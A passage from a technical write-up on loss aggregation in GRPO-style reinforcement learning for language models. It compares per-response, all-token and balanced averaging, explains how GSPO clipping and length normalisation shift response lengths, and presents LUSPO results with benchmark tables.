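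Huang and colleagues raise a different objection, that all-token averaging gives wrong answers more weight in the loss when they are longer than correct ones. In their runs, this kept the loss well above zero. But a nonzero loss is expected with such a length difference, even if nothing is wrong. With eight correct answers of 500 tokens and eight wrong ones of 1,000, the loss is 0.33 before the policy has changed.

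Dividing the loss by a constant produces an average update that matches the policy gradient formula, and it gives wrong answers the same relative weight within a group as averaging over tokens does. The imbalance in weight therefore doesn't bias the average update, although it could make individual updates noisier.

Their alternative, balanced aggregation, averages over the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. These are the average accuracies on six benchmarks at the end of training:

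| Policy and training data | Per response | All tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Neither standard rule is better in every case. Huang and colleagues suggest that all-token averaging works better when response lengths vary widely, and per-response averaging when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. Most of the differences between the two rules' results are small, so they support that explanation only weakly.

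Balanced aggregation also keeps a weaker form of the length effect. In a group with eight equally long wrong answers, doubling the length of one reduces the penalty on every wrong token by about 11%.

### Why the effect is stronger in GSPO

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i},$$

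where $y_i$ is the response, $x$ is the prompt and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the response. The exponent puts the same factor of $1/T_i$ into the gradient as GRPO's averaging does. When GSPO clips a response, it removes all the response's tokens from the update at once.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that this clipping strengthens the length effect. In GRPO, the pressures from correct and wrong answers roughly balance. In their GSPO runs, a correct answer stayed in the update until its ratio rose above 1.0025, while a wrong one dropped out when its ratio fell below 0.998. They say the tighter limit removes more wrong answers, so correct answers dominate the update and dividing by length pushes the policy towards shorter responses.

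They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with both methods, changing only the loss. Responses lengthened with GRPO and shortened with GSPO. When they added harder mathematics problems to the training data, responses lengthened with GSPO too, so the task also affects length. The paper doesn't report how many correct and wrong answers the clipping removed, so that part of the explanation is untested.

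Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by the response's length, which cancels the $1/T_i$. Responses became about 50% to 60% longer than with GSPO, and accuracy rose:

| Policy | Average tokens, GSPO | Average tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

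The averages combine correct and wrong answers, so they can't show whether the correct ones grew more, as the explanation predicts.

Removing the division thus lengthened responses here but restrained their growth in the Dr. GRPO experiments. The two results are compatible because the division pushes the lengths of correct and wrong answers in opposite directions, and the balance between these effects varies. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes another case in which the division favours short outputs. Its model identifies objects in crowded images, and early in training its shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages. Per-response averaging would therefore have taught it to report fewer objects.

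### Length changes that remain without the division

Responses can still grow very long when the loss isn't divided by each response's length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports results for Qwen3-4B-Base trained with the loss averaged over all tokens. Without a length penalty, the model's responses on AIME 2024 averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and its accuracy was 19.5%. With a length penalty, they averaged about 6,600 tokens, and accuracy was 24.7%.

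Across the trained policies, longer responses generally made the most common answer to a problem more likely to be correct. But individual responses also disagreed with that answer more often, so a single attempt was no more likely to be correct.

The number of policy updates per batch also affected length. In preliminary runs with DAPO's settings, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses became shorter and less accurate with 16 updates per batch, but grew steadily longer with stable accuracy when there was only one.

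Wrong answers can be longer than correct ones even without the division by length, so a gap in length does not prove that the division is having an effect. The base model behind R1-Zero already wrote longer wrong answers before any reinforcement learning. Fatemi and colleagues found the same in Phi-4, a model not trained for long reasoning, whose responses to competition problems averaged 529 tokens when correct and 1,107 when wrong.

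Penalties on long wrong answers may still be important for keeping responses short. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tests a method that samples 16 responses per prompt and trains on only the shortest eight. The method was meant to shorten responses, but they became longer than with no filter. The paper's tentative explanation is that the filter removed the long wrong answers from training, so the policy never learned to avoid them. Per-response averaging keeps those answers in training but reduces the penalty on each of their tokens.
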